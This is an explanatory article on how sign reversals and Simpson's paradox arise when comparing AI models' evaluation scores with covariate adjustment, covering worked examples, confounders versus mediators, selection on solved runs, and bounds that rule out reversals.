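# Sign reversals in covariate-adjusted comparisons of AI models, and how to check for them

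## What an adjusted comparison is and how its sign can reverse

Evaluations of AI models usually compare average scores. If one model solves 70% of its tasks and another solves 45%, the first leads by 25 points. An adjusted comparison uses the same scores but also accounts for something else that differed between the two models, such as how hard their tasks were. The adjusted lead may be smaller than the unadjusted one, disappear, or change sign, so that the model with the higher average comes out behind.

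The sign can change even when the arithmetic is correct. Whether the adjusted sign is the right one depends on why the covariate differed between the models. If one model happened to receive easier tasks, the adjusted sign is the better guide to which model is more able. If the model itself caused the difference, say by working longer on each answer, adjusting can remove part of what makes it better, and the raw sign may be the right one.

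### A worked example

In an invented example, two versions of a model each make 200 attempts at coding tasks. A separate team chose the tasks and ran the tests for each version, so neither version influenced which tasks it received. The new version's team happened to pick mostly easy tasks, and the old version's team picked mostly hard ones.

| | New version | Old version | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
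| Easy tasks | 128 of 160 solved (80%) | 34 of 40 solved (85%) | −5 points |
| Hard tasks | 12 of 40 solved (30%) | 56 of 160 solved (35%) | −5 points |
| All tasks | 140 of 200 solved (70%) | 90 of 200 solved (45%) | +25 points |

The new version leads by 25 points overall but trails by 5 points on both easy and hard tasks. This happens because easy tasks make up 80% of the new version's attempts and only 20% of the old version's. The new version's overall score is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%, and the old version's is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 35% = 45%. Both averages are correct, but they cover different mixes of tasks. If each version's tasks were half easy and half hard, the new version would score 55% and the old one 60%.

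*Version* indicates which model is being scored, with 1 for the new one and 0 for the old one. A *covariate* is any other measured quantity in the comparison. Here it is task difficulty, and other common ones are domain, compute and response length. A *stratum* is a group of tasks with the same covariate value, so the easy tasks form one stratum and the hard tasks another. The *raw difference* is the difference in average score before adjusting for any covariate, which is 25 points in this table. *Target weights* are the shares an analyst gives to each kind of task when combining the results into one number, such as half easy and half hard. The choice of weights doesn't matter here because the gap is −5 in both strata, so any weights give −5 as long as both versions get the same ones.

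With real data of this size, we couldn't be confident that the new version is worse, because a difference of five percentage points on 40 easy tasks is just two tasks. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, illustrate a similar reversal with a table of 80 patients and suggest multiplying every number by 10,000 to rule out chance as an explanation. The reader can do the same with the numbers here.

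### What the regression estimates

Analysts usually get the adjusted figure from a regression, since a table with several covariates soon has more cells than data. A regression is a formula for predicting one quantity from others. The simplest one for this example is

score = a + b × version

where the score is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. Software picks the values of a and b that make the squared prediction errors add up to as little as possible. For the old version the formula predicts a, and for the new version a + b. By this measure the best single prediction for a group is the group's average, so a comes out at 0.45 and b at 0.25. A number that multiplies a variable in such a formula is that variable's *coefficient*. The coefficient on version is, so far, just the raw difference.

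Now let difficulty in, with the value 1 for a hard task and 0 for an easy one:

score = a + b × version + c × hard

The best values are now a = 0.85, b = −0.05 and c = −0.50. They reproduce all four success rates in the table exactly (for the old version on hard tasks, 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35), which would almost never happen with real data. The new value of b is the *adjusted difference*, which is the coefficient on version in a regression that also contains one or more covariates. The adjusted difference is −5 points, while the raw difference was +25. A *sign reversal* is when the two have opposite signs, as they do here. An exact formula gives the size of the change from the raw to the adjusted difference, which depends on how strongly difficulty is associated with version and with the score.

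People often describe the −5 as the new version's advantage "holding difficulty fixed". This means that the figure compares predictions for two attempts at tasks of the same difficulty, one by each version, not that anyone actually fixed the difficulty. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, stress the "if" in such a figure. In their simulated data on 1,000 men, those with a higher birth weight had a blood pressure 2.49 mmHg higher on average than the others, but 2.94 mmHg lower when the regression included current body weight. The second number describes what would happen if bigger and smaller babies grew into equally heavy adults. They generally don't, and birth weight may well affect blood pressure partly through adult weight.

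How useful the "if" is depends on the covariate's role. A *confounder* is a covariate that affects the score and differs between the versions for reasons other than the version itself. Difficulty is a confounder in the worked example because the two teams chose the tasks. A *mediator* is a covariate that the version changes and that in turn affects the score. Response length is often a mediator, as when a new version writes longer answers and the extra length helps it get them right.

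An adjusted comparison also depends on *overlap*, the range of covariate values at which both versions have been observed. Both versions in the example attempted easy and hard tasks, so the data contain a direct comparison in each stratum, even if it is based on few attempts. If the new version had never attempted a hard task, there would be no comparison on hard tasks, and any figure for them would depend on the assumption that the gap on easy tasks also holds on hard ones.

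### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call the pattern in the table Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association between two variables that emerges, disappears or reverses when the population is divided into subpopulations. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) describes the version that matters for model comparisons, in which a model is better in every case but worse in overall performance.

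The effect was known before Edward Simpson published his paper in 1951. Karl Pearson described something similar in 1899. According to Laussy's *Simpson paradox*, the length and breadth of skulls had a correlation of 0.087 among males and −0.042 among females, but 0.197 when Pearson pooled the two. George Udny Yule gave a more detailed treatment in 1903. In Simpson's own medical example, treatment went with better recovery among men (about 61% against 57%) and among women (44% against 40%), but overall half of the treated patients recovered and so did half of the untreated, so the association disappeared rather than changing sign. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, points out that Pearson, Yule and Simpson all reported associations that disappear, and credits the first true sign reversal to Cohen and Nagel in 1934. Blyth first called the effect a "paradox" in 1972.

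The literature has other names for much the same thing, which are useful as search terms. Tu and colleagues use "Lord's paradox" when the outcome is continuous and the comparison is between two groups, and "suppression" when every variable is continuous. They regard both as the same phenomenon as Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* disputes the inclusion of Lord's paradox.

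*Odds are the sign is right* (Knaeble and Chan, 2018) cites a calculation by Pavlides and Perlman in which about one in sixty randomly generated tables shows a full reversal. This is only slightly reassuring for evaluation logs, because testing teams sometimes send the hard problems to one model, and randomly generated tables don't account for that.

In a *fully crossed design*, every version attempts every task the same number of times, which prevents sign reversals when adjusting for a property of the tasks, such as difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reversal requires the variable used to divide the data to be correlated with what is being compared. Here that correlation is zero because every version gets the same mix of easy and hard tasks. The design does not prevent reversals from covariates that arise during the attempt, such as response length, because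 two versions can write answers of very different lengths to the same tasks.

Some reversals have sources other than confounders, as Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*. One such source is chance, since a small sample can contain an accidental association that produces a reversal without any causal explanation.

### Leads that shrink, vanish or reverse only in places

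Most adjustments do not reverse the sign. A lead of 25 points may vanish, or it may shrink to 10 because the task mix accounted for some of it.

When a lead reverses in some strata but not in others, the new version is better at one kind of task and worse at another, and there may be no paradox. This is called an *interaction*, which means that a version's advantage differs with the value of a covariate. The worked example has no interaction, since the gap is −5 in both strata. Interactions between models are common. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of model pairs swap places between science questions and questions on art and sports. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) is a coding benchmark on which seven models made five runs at each task. The two leaders were 40 points or more apart on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra ahead on six. The models faced the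 same tasks, so an uneven mix of tasks cannot explain why the lead changed.

Writers sometimes confuse Simpson's paradox with interaction. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to reduce one bias makes others worse. It finds no such effect overall, but significant harm in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper presents this as Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term more strictly, requiring the relationship to reverse in all of the subpopulations. Under that usage, harm confined to the ambiguous contexts would count as an interaction. It is still a good reason to check the results for each type of context as well as the average.

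Knaeble and Chan distinguish a strong form of the paradox, in which the differences within both of two strata have the opposite sign from the raw difference, from a weak form, in which only one does. They prove that the strong form always flips the sign of the regression coefficient. The coefficient can also change sign when the difference within one stratum still has the same sign as the raw difference, so a negative adjusted difference does not prove that the new version does worse in every stratum.

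### Two opposite errors

A model's raw lead can be misleading if the model was tested on an easier mix of tasks. For example, *vla-eval* (2026), a testing framework for robot-control models, tracks more than 509 models across 17 benchmarks, but 81% of them have results on only one. Two such models will often have no tasks in common, so the gap between their published success rates may reflect differences between the tasks as much as differences between the models.

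Some benchmark builders prevent this problem. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), which compares search and retrieval models, ranks only those with results on every task. Where that is impossible, it is more honest to claim less. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), language models answered 62% of the English questions correctly and 48% of those in Indian languages. The questions came from two benchmarks that may differ in subject and difficulty, so the paper describes the gap without attributing it to language. It also compares results within three levels of difficulty, based on how many of the other models answered each question correctly.

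The opposite error is to trust an adjustment that removes part of a real advantage. The numbers in the worked example could also come from a comparison in which both versions attempt the same 200 tasks and the rows of the table are long and short answers instead of easy and hard tasks. The new version has learned to work through problems at length and gives long answers on 160 tasks, while the old version does so on 40. The new version still trails by 5 points among both long and short answers. But it solves 140 of the 200 tasks and the old version solves only 90, so an analyst who reported only the adjusted difference of −5 points would recommend the wrong model to anyone who simply wants tasks solved.

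Lindley and Novick made this argument with patients and plants. In their medical table, 50% of treated patients recover, compared with 40% of untreated patients, but within each sex the recovery rate is 10 percentage points higher for the untreated. The doctor gave the treatment mostly to men, who recover more often anyway, so the treatment is a bad one. Lindley and Novick then keep the numbers but replace the treatment with a white variety of a plant, recovery with a high yield, and sex with height. The white variety does better overall but worse among tall plants and among short plants, and here it seems the right one to grow. Pearl attributes the difference to the fact that the variety affects how tall a plant grows, whereas a treatment does not affect a patient's sex. The figures are identical in both examples, so no calculation on the table could reveal this. Arah (2008), in *The role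 of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, accordingly treats the choice between the unadjusted and the adjusted estimate as a causal question about which covariates to adjust for.

Sometimes neither the raw nor the adjusted figure is enough on its own. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) tests whether similar reasoning in two languages indicates that a model's answers are correct. The raw contrast between questions the model got right in both languages and questions on which it gave the same wrong answer in both is +0.293. Matching the questions on difficulty, measured by the number of languages in which the model answered correctly, reduces the contrast to +0.073, with an interval that includes zero. But this measure of difficulty is itself based on correct answers, so matching on it also removes some of the signal being tested. The paper therefore treats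 the adjusted value as a lower bound, but still does not take the raw contrast as evidence of anything beyond difficulty.

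## Choosing the question and the covariates

The right covariates depend on what is meant by "Is the new version better?" A company that wants its support tickets solved doesn't care how the new version does so. A researcher testing a training method has to rule out that the new version did better only because it had more computing power. The two can reach different answers from the same logs, and both can be correct.

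The table lists five common questions. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. The inference budget is the amount a model may use to answer, usually counted in tokens (the word fragments that language models process and generate).

| Question | What it means | Put in the regression | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better as deployed? | Which version gets more of a user's work done with its usual settings and tools | Difficulty and domain, if the versions' logged tasks differ, with target weights that match the user's work | Tokens, response length, tools, training compute |
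| Better on the same tasks? | Which version solves more of a fixed set of tasks in one test set-up | Difficulty and domain, and tools if testers supplied different ones | Tokens, response length, training compute |
| Better at equal training compute? | Which training methods get more out of the same compute | Training compute, difficulty, domain | Tokens, response length, release date |
| Better at equal inference budget? | Which version solves more when both may spend the same amount | Tokens, difficulty, domain | Training compute, release date |
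| Better apart from style? | Which version's answers people would prefer at equal length and with similar formatting | Response length, formatting, difficulty, domain | Training compute, release date |

In a fully crossed design, adjusting for difficulty and domain doesn't change the coefficient on version in the first two rows. Adjusting for them does change it in the last two, for a reason shown in the causal diagrams below. Training compute has only one value per version, so two versions aren't enough to answer the third question, and regressions that control for compute need many models.

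Even "as deployed" can mean more than one quantity. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) distinguishes the average value a model would have if the whole target population used it from its value in a particular context. A company choosing one model for everybody needs the average, while a company that can send each request to a different model needs the value for each kind of request. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the effect of giving people access to an AI system from the effect on those who use it, and recommends reporting the two separately. They can differ widely if, for example, half the staff ignore a new assistant.

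### Defining the target before the analysis

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, propose that evaluators write it down before choosing a method, using a scheme adapted from a 2019 international guideline for clinical trials. The evaluator starts with the objective and the models under test, then specifies the population of tasks, how to obtain the data and handle problems in it, the metric, and how to combine the results into one number. The last step is to choose a formula for estimating that number and a way to express the uncertainty.

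Suppose a software company is deciding whether to switch coding assistants. Its estimand might be the difference between the shares of last quarter's tickets that the two assistants would solve at default settings. A ticket counts as solved if the result passes the company's tests, a run that times out counts as a failure, and all tickets have equal weight. Changing any of these choices could change the result. Leaving out runs that time out would favour an assistant that often runs out of time, and weighting tickets by the hours they would have taken an engineer would make the hard ones count for more.

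Binette and Reiter use two models from 2023 to show how much the mix of tasks can matter. On a benchmark of formatting instructions, Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeded on 80% and 45%. With these rates, Llama leads if more than about 53% of the questions are easy, and Mistral leads if fewer are. An unweighted average depends on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions, which nobody chose as the target. Binette and Reiter suggest defining the scope more clearly, or reporting several narrow scopes and being open about how to combine them.

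Binette and Reiter also count problems with the data as part of the estimand. Binette helped to evaluate a system that grouped patent records by inventor. Annotators could start from the system's own predictions and correct them, which biased the labels towards the system. They say the evaluation measured the gap between the predictions and a version with the obvious errors corrected, and that the report should have named this as its target instead of mentioning the bias as a caveat. An evaluation of AI models has the same problem if its graders see one version's answer before they decide what the correct answer is.

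*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains why both models need the same estimand. Comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate is not a fair way to compare the treatments, however large the samples. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the term "target substitution" for replacing a hard question with one whose answer is easier to compute. Reporting a length-adjusted difference to someone who asked which model to deploy would be an example.

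### Confounders, mediators and selection

Causal diagrams help an analyst to get from the question to the covariates. An arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first would change the second, at least some of the time. If a company sends its hard tasks to one version and its easy tasks to the other, difficulty is a confounder:

```
        difficulty
        ↙        ↘
   version ────→ score
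```

The two versions' scores now differ for two reasons. One is the effect of the version itself, shown by the bottom arrow. The other is that the mix of easy and hard tasks differed between the versions, shown by the path through the top of the diagram. Comparing tasks of equal difficulty blocks the upper path and leaves the effect of the version.

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) point out in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* that a covariate can block such a path without directly causing both ends. In the previous section's worked example, the testing team determined both which version ran and how hard its tasks were. The path went from version back to team, then to difficulty, then to score, and adjusting for difficulty was enough to block it.

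When the version itself changes the covariate, one arrow points the other way:

```
        tokens used
        ↗         ↘
   version ────→ score
```

When a version affects the score partly through the number of tokens it uses, its total effect includes both that indirect effect and its direct effect. Suppose the new version uses 5,000 more tokens per task, every extra 1,000 tokens adds 2 points to the score, and the new version would score 3 points lower than the old one if both used the same number. Switching gains 10 points through the extra tokens and loses 3 directly, so the total effect is +7. A regression that includes tokens would remove the 10 points and give −3, the direct effect. Cinelli and colleagues add that adjusting for a covariate that is only a result of the mediator, here the number of tokens, also removes some of the indirect effect. The price of each run is an example,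 because it mostly depends on the number of tokens.

Sometimes we want the direct effect. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of male and 35% of female graduate applicants, but most departments showed no significant bias against women, and a few admitted women at a higher rate than men. Dong and colleagues treat department as a mediator, since an applicant's sex can affect which department they apply to. To find out whether admissions committees treated women worse, we should compare applicants within departments, even though that removes part of the total effect of sex on admission. The "equal inference budget" and "apart from style" questions are also about direct effects.

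These questions need extra care because difficulty usually affects the number of tokens too. If the new version writes more on every task, its 10,000-token runs will tend to be on easier tasks than the old version's, so it will look better at 10,000 tokens than it really is. This can happen even if both versions attempted identical tasks, so the regression has to include difficulty as well as tokens. It is often simpler to give both versions the same token limit before the test.

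### Selecting on a consequence of the version

An analyst can create the same kind of bias without adding any covariate, by keeping only some of the runs. A popular measure of efficiency is the average number of tokens a model used on the tasks it solved. Whether it solved a task depends on both the version and the difficulty, and difficulty also affects the number of tokens:

```
   version ────→ solved ←──── difficulty
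        ↘                     ↙
              tokens used
```

Here the outcome is tokens used. The path through "solved" is closed as long as the analyst keeps all the runs, but selecting only the solved runs opens it. Pearl gives the example of two independent coin tosses. If we know that at least one came up tails, learning that the first was heads tells us that the second was tails. Similarly, if we know that a weak version solved a task, we can guess that the task was easy.

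In the following invented example, both versions attempt the same 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. For simplicity, each version uses the same number of tokens on every task of a given difficulty, whether or not it succeeds.

| | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per easy task | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Tokens per hard task | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Easy tasks solved | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Hard tasks solved | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
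| Average tokens on solved tasks | 11,000 | 7,000 |
| Average tokens on all tasks | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| All tokens divided by tasks solved | 15,000 | 30,000 |

The new version uses 20% fewer tokens than the old one on every task, but its average token use on solved tasks is 57% higher. It looks wasteful because it solved hard tasks that the old version failed. Of its 80 solved tasks, 35 are hard, compared with 5 of the old version's 50.

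One remedy is to compare only tasks that both versions solved. *Ring-Zero* (2026) does this with five models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and reports that its own model averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any of the others. In the invented example, if the new version solved everything the old one did, the shared set has 45 easy and 5 hard tasks, and the averages are 5,600 and 7,000 tokens, which recovers the 20% reduction. But the shared set is mostly easy, so with real data we would learn little from it about token use on the hard tasks, where the new version has its advantage.

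Another remedy is to count the tokens from failed runs as well. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) divides all the correct answers by all the tokens and reports the result per 1,000 tokens. It doesn't average the ratios for individual tasks, because short, lucky successes could then count for too much. By this measure, the new version gets 0.067 correct answers per 1,000 tokens and the old one 0.033. That two-to-one advantage combines the new version's lower token use per run with its higher success rate, so it reflects the tokens used per correct answer, whereas the 20% saving is in tokens per attempt.

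Failed runs use too many tokens to ignore. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) covers 27 models on 191 tool-use tasks. Failed runs made up a larger share of every model's tokens than of its tasks, and the typical model used about twice as many rounds of generation when it failed as when it succeeded.

The same bias can arise whenever the version affects which runs the analyst sees. For example, the logs may contain only finished runs, or the ratings may come only from users who chose to give them.

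### What role each covariate plays

| Covariate | Usual role | When the role changes |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Confounder, if testers or users decide which version gets which task | Mediator, if people give a better version harder work |
| Domain | Confounder, for the same reason | Mediator, if a new version attracts new kinds of work |
| Training compute | Part of how the developer made the version better | Confounder, if the question is about training methods |
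| Tokens used | Mediator | A token limit is a confounder if testers set different limits for the two versions |
| Response length | Mediator | An unwanted influence on the score, if the question is about quality apart from style |
| Tools | Confounder, if testers gave the versions different tools | Part of the version if it ships with them, and a mediator if it decides when to use them |
| Release date | Stand-in for compute, training methods and the chance that test questions were in the training data | Useful for comparing a model with others of its time |

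Analysts adjust for difficulty more often than for any other covariate, but the way they label difficulty can itself produce a sign reversal. Suppose a team calls a task "easy" if its current model usually solves it. When the team relabels the tasks using a better model, the easiest of the hard tasks move into the easy group, where they are harder than the rest. Both groups now contain harder tasks on average, so success rates can fall in both while the overall rate rises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this pattern in American college admission tests. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal SAT score rose from 501 to 516, but it fell among students with each school grade from A+ to C. Schools had become more generous with grades, so each group lost its best students to the group above. A team can avoid this problem by setting its difficulty labels before it tests either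 model and keeping them unchanged.

Token count is a poor substitute for a difficulty label. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts mathematics problems into four levels of difficulty and finds that some models use fewer tokens on failed runs at the harder levels. Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens on failed runs at the lowest level and 73,900 at the highest. The paper's simplest interpretation is that models give up on lines of reasoning sooner when a problem is hard. An analyst who assumed that longer runs meant harder tasks would rank some of these problems in the wrong order.

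Release date is always available as a covariate, but adjusting for it can remove the improvement the analyst wants to measure, because developers improve their models over time. With only two versions, release date has the same problem as training compute, since it always changes with the version.

### Why the data cannot choose

The medical and plant examples in the previous section used the same table but required opposite conclusions. Pearl explains that no statistical test can separate such cases, because the confounder diagram and the mediator diagram can generate exactly the same tables of results. Choosing between the diagrams requires information from outside the table, such as who assigned the tasks.

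Pearl proves that an action that makes success more likely in every subpopulation must also make it more likely overall, provided that the action doesn't change the sizes of the subpopulations. So if the choice of version doesn't affect which tasks come in, a version that is truly worse on both easy and hard tasks can't be better overall, even if its raw average is higher. The guarantee no longer applies if the version changes the sizes of the groups, as when tasks are grouped by answer length and one version writes more long answers.

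Adding more covariates is not a safe default either. In one of Pearl's examples, students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't, lower grades after adjusting for age, and higher grades again after also adjusting for parents' income. He also constructs a diagram in which each added covariate can reverse the sign, and the correct answer alternates between the pooled and the stratified data.

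Adjusting for a covariate can bias the comparison even if the covariate was settled before the version ran. Suppose a helpdesk marks a ticket as urgent if it comes from a large customer or if the problem is hard. Large customers get the new version, small ones get the old version, and their problems are equally hard on average, so the raw comparison is fair. But among urgent tickets, those from small customers are all hard, while those from large customers include both easy and hard problems. Adjusting for urgency therefore makes the new version look better than it is. Cinelli and colleagues include this structure in their list of bad controls, and note that the adjustment would have been acceptable by the standards of traditional econometrics textbooks.

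*Simpson's Paradox: A Singularity of Statistical and Inductive Inference* (2021) objects that Pearl does not seem to have considered cases in which the pooled and stratified figures are both correct, depending on the context. This is a fair point about reporting AI evaluations, since the raw difference can be right for a buyer while the length-adjusted difference is right for a researcher studying answer quality. It is a weaker objection to Pearl's method, which gives one answer for each effect the analyst specifies.

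Dong and colleagues raise a more serious challenge by describing reversals that don't come from confounding, which they define broadly to include neglected mediators and common effects. Besides chance, one source is a badly chosen aggregate variable. A product name that covers several models might be an example, because "the effect of the version" would then depend on which model answered. Another source is units that affect one another, as could happen when an agent's later runs use notes from its earlier ones. An ordinary diagram with one arrow from version to score doesn't show either problem, so an analyst should check what "version" and "run" refer to before drawing it.

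The same dispute arises with continuous covariates, where it is called Lord's paradox. In 1967 the psychologist Frederic Lord imagined two statisticians studying how much weight male and female students gained over a university year. One compared average gains and found no difference, since neither group's average had changed. The other used a regression to adjust for initial weight and found that men gained more than women who started at the same weight. An analyst asking which of two models improved more after extra training faces the same choice between comparing the gains and comparing the final scores after adjusting for the initial ones.

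Pearl argues that both statisticians were right, because one estimated the total effect of sex on weight gain and the other estimated the direct effect. Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, find this explanation insufficient. They argue that both methods can be attempts to estimate the same quantity, the effect on the part of the change that the starting value had not already determined. They add that outside randomised experiments the two methods tend to be biased in opposite directions. When the groups differ at the start, comparing gains can underestimate the effect or give it the wrong sign. Adjusting for the starting value can exaggerate the effect when that value is measured with error. They recommend taking several baseline measurements to reduce this error, which for a model means running the benchmark more than once before the extra training begins.

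## The arithmetic of a sign reversal

The data can't show whether the raw or the adjusted difference answers the question, but they do determine how far apart the two are. With one covariate, the distance is a product of two numbers:

raw difference = adjusted difference + (effect of the covariate on the score) × (difference in the covariate between versions)

The "effect" is the covariate's coefficient in the regression, whether or not it is causal. The last term is the new version's average value of the covariate minus the old version's.

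This follows from how least squares works. In the regression score = a + b × version + c × hard, the best values leave prediction errors that average zero for each version. If the new version's runs scored above their predictions on average, a larger b would fit better. So each version's average score equals its average prediction:

new version's average = a + b + c × (new version's share of hard tasks)

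old version's average = a + c × (old version's share of hard tasks)

Subtracting the old version's line from the new version's gives the identity. In the worked example, b is −5 points and c is −50 points. Hard tasks make up 20% of the new version's attempts and 80% of the old version's, a difference of −0.6:

25 = −5 + (−50 × −0.6)

The new version's easier mix of tasks added 30 points to the raw difference, turning a 5-point deficit into a 25-point lead. A much smaller imbalance would also have reversed the sign, because with these coefficients the raw difference is positive whenever the new version's share of hard tasks is more than 5/50, or 10 percentage points, below the old version's.

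Econometricians call the product "omitted-variable bias", but it is a bias only if the adjusted difference is the right one. The name doesn't fit the earlier token example, where the product is the 10 points the new version gained by using more tokens.

The identity holds only if both differences come from the same runs. If some runs have no difficulty label, most software silently drops them from the adjusted regression, and the analyst then has to drop them from the raw comparison too.

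The identity also fails for logistic regression, which many analysts prefer when a task is either solved or not. Its coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose two versions attempt the same tasks, half of them easy. The new version solves 80% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, and the old version solves 50% and 20%. The difference is 30 percentage points on both easy and hard tasks, and also overall. The odds ratio is 4 on both easy and hard tasks, but 3.4 overall. Under a 1987 theorem by Good and Mittal, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving both versions the same mix keeps the overall difference within the range of the stratum differences, but does not do the same for the log odds ratio. A logistic coefficient that changes after adjustment is therefore not evidence that the task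 mix differed.

### How strong the covariate has to be

The product in the identity is zero if the covariate has the same average for both versions, or if it doesn't help to predict the score among runs of the same version. A covariate has to be related to both version and score before it can change the sign, and correlations show how strongly. If the raw correlation between version and score is positive, the sign reverses exactly when

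r(version, covariate) × r(covariate, score) > r(version, score)

Knaeble and Chan prove this from a textbook formula. In units of standard deviations, the adjusted coefficient is r(version, score) minus the product on the left, divided by 1 − r(version, covariate)². The divisor is always positive, so the sign depends on the subtraction. In the worked example, the correlation is −0.6 between version and hard and −0.475 between hard and score. Their product is 0.285, which exceeds the raw correlation of 0.253.

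No correlation is larger than 1, so both correlations on the left must be larger in absolute value than the raw one, and at least one must be larger than its square root. This makes large leads hard to reverse. A 5-point lead reverses if the new version's share of hard tasks was 23 percentage points lower and hard tasks lower the score by 23 points, since 0.23 × 0.23 is about 0.053. For a 25-point lead, two equal figures would both have to be above 50. Cornfield and colleagues made a similar argument about smoking in 1959, as Knaeble and Chan recount. Smokers had so much more lung cancer that any hidden cause would have to be at least as strongly associated with the disease as smoking was, and nobody had found one.

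Success rates by stratum allow another quick check. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan, 2024) shows that with two strata, a full reversal can occur only if both versions do better in one stratum than either does in the other. The worked example meets this condition, with rates of 30% and 35% on hard tasks and 80% and 85% on easy ones. If the hard-task rates were 77% and 82% instead, the old version's worst rate (82%) would be above the new version's best (80%), so no mix of tasks could put the new version ahead.

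A large sample doesn't protect a lead from reversal. Analysts usually judge significance by a *t-statistic*, the coefficient divided by its standard error, with values beyond about 2 counting as significant. The raw lead in the worked example reverses despite a t-statistic of 5.2. *On the minimum strength of (unobserved) covariates to overturn an insignificant result* (Tsao, Perry and Cinelli, 2024) points out that for a fixed t-statistic, a covariate of a given strength changes the estimate by a larger proportion when the sample is larger. This is because the same t-statistic in a larger sample corresponds to a smaller lead. By the formula the paper uses, a covariate would have to explain about 23% of the variation in version, and 23% of the variation in score that version leaves unexplained, to bring the example's lead to zero. If the same t-statistic came from 40,000 runs instead of 400,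 2.6% of each would be enough.

### Several covariates at once

With more covariates the identity gains one product for each. Suppose a new version leads by 8 points, had 30 percentage points fewer hard tasks, and had a search tool in 30 percentage points fewer of its runs. In a regression with both covariates, hard tasks score 40 points lower and the tool adds 10 points:

8 = −1 + (−40 × −0.3) + (10 × −0.3)

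The task mix contributed 12 points, the missing tool subtracted 3, and the adjusted difference is −1. These contributions are specific to this regression. Adjusting for difficulty alone would not necessarily give 8 − 12 = −4, because the coefficient on difficulty may change when the tool variable is dropped.

The correlation condition also applies when the regression already includes some covariates, but *partial correlations* replace the ordinary ones when checking whether one more covariate would flip the sign. The partial correlation between version and score is the correlation between what is left of each after subtracting what the existing covariates predict.

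Checking every combination this way soon becomes impractical, since ten covariates have 1,024 subsets. Knaeble and Dutter (2015), in *Reversals of least-squares estimates and model-independent estimation for directions of unique effects*, prove a bound that covers all of them. It uses the *multiple correlation* R, which is the square root of the share of variance that a set of covariates explains. If

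R(covariates, version) × R(covariates, score) < |r(version, score)|

then no subset of the covariates can reverse the raw sign. Suppose the raw correlation is 0.25, and ten covariates together explain 10% of the variance in version and 36% of the variance in score. The multiple correlations are 0.32 and 0.6, and their product is 0.19. Two regressions have ruled out a reversal in all 1,024. The bound only works in this direction, because a product above 0.25 shows that a reversal is possible and not that one occurs.

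Knaeble and Dutter try the method on data from 155 countries, where the Human Development Index has a correlation of 0.91 with average cholesterol. Meat consumption has correlations of 0.82 with the index and 0.81 with cholesterol. The product of these two correlations is 0.66, which is less than 0.91, so adjusting for meat consumption can't reverse the sign.

Covariates that have little correlation with version or score can still reverse the sign together, so low individual correlations don't justify dropping them without checking the multiple correlations. Knaeble and Dutter construct data in which two covariates each have almost no correlation with either variable, yet adjusting for both changes a coefficient of about 0.5 to −1. The start time and end time of each run in an evaluation log could be such a pair. Neither is likely to predict the score well alone, but together they give the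 run's duration, which may predict it well. In another of Knaeble and Dutter's constructions, adjusting for either covariate alone reverses the sign and adjusting for both restores it, so the sign from a regression with all the covariates doesn't show what sign a regression with fewer would give.

Tsao and colleagues derive a comparable bound for significance. In their example, the raw t-statistic is 1 with 100 degrees of freedom, and 40 covariates together explain 8% of the variation in the variable of interest and 8% of the remaining variation in the outcome. None of the roughly one trillion regressions that adjust for a subset of these covariates can produce a t-statistic above 1.83.

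### Leamer's rule

Readers of a published regression often have only a table of coefficients and t-statistics. *S-values* (Leamer, 2015) restates a 1975 theorem they can apply to such a table, which says that dropping a covariate can't change the sign of another coefficient whose t-statistic is larger in absolute value than the covariate's. Suppose a paper reports t-statistics of 3.1 for version, 2.0 for response length and 12 for difficulty. Dropping response length could not have changed which version was ahead, but dropping difficulty might have.

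With one covariate, the raw difference has the same sign as

t(version) + r(version, covariate) × t(covariate)

where both t-statistics come from the adjusted regression. The correlation is always smaller than 1 in size, so the covariate's term can't outweigh a larger t-statistic on version. In the worked example the t-statistics are −0.9 for version and −9.2 for hard, and the sum is −0.9 + (−0.6 × −9.2) = 4.6. The sum is positive, as is the raw difference.

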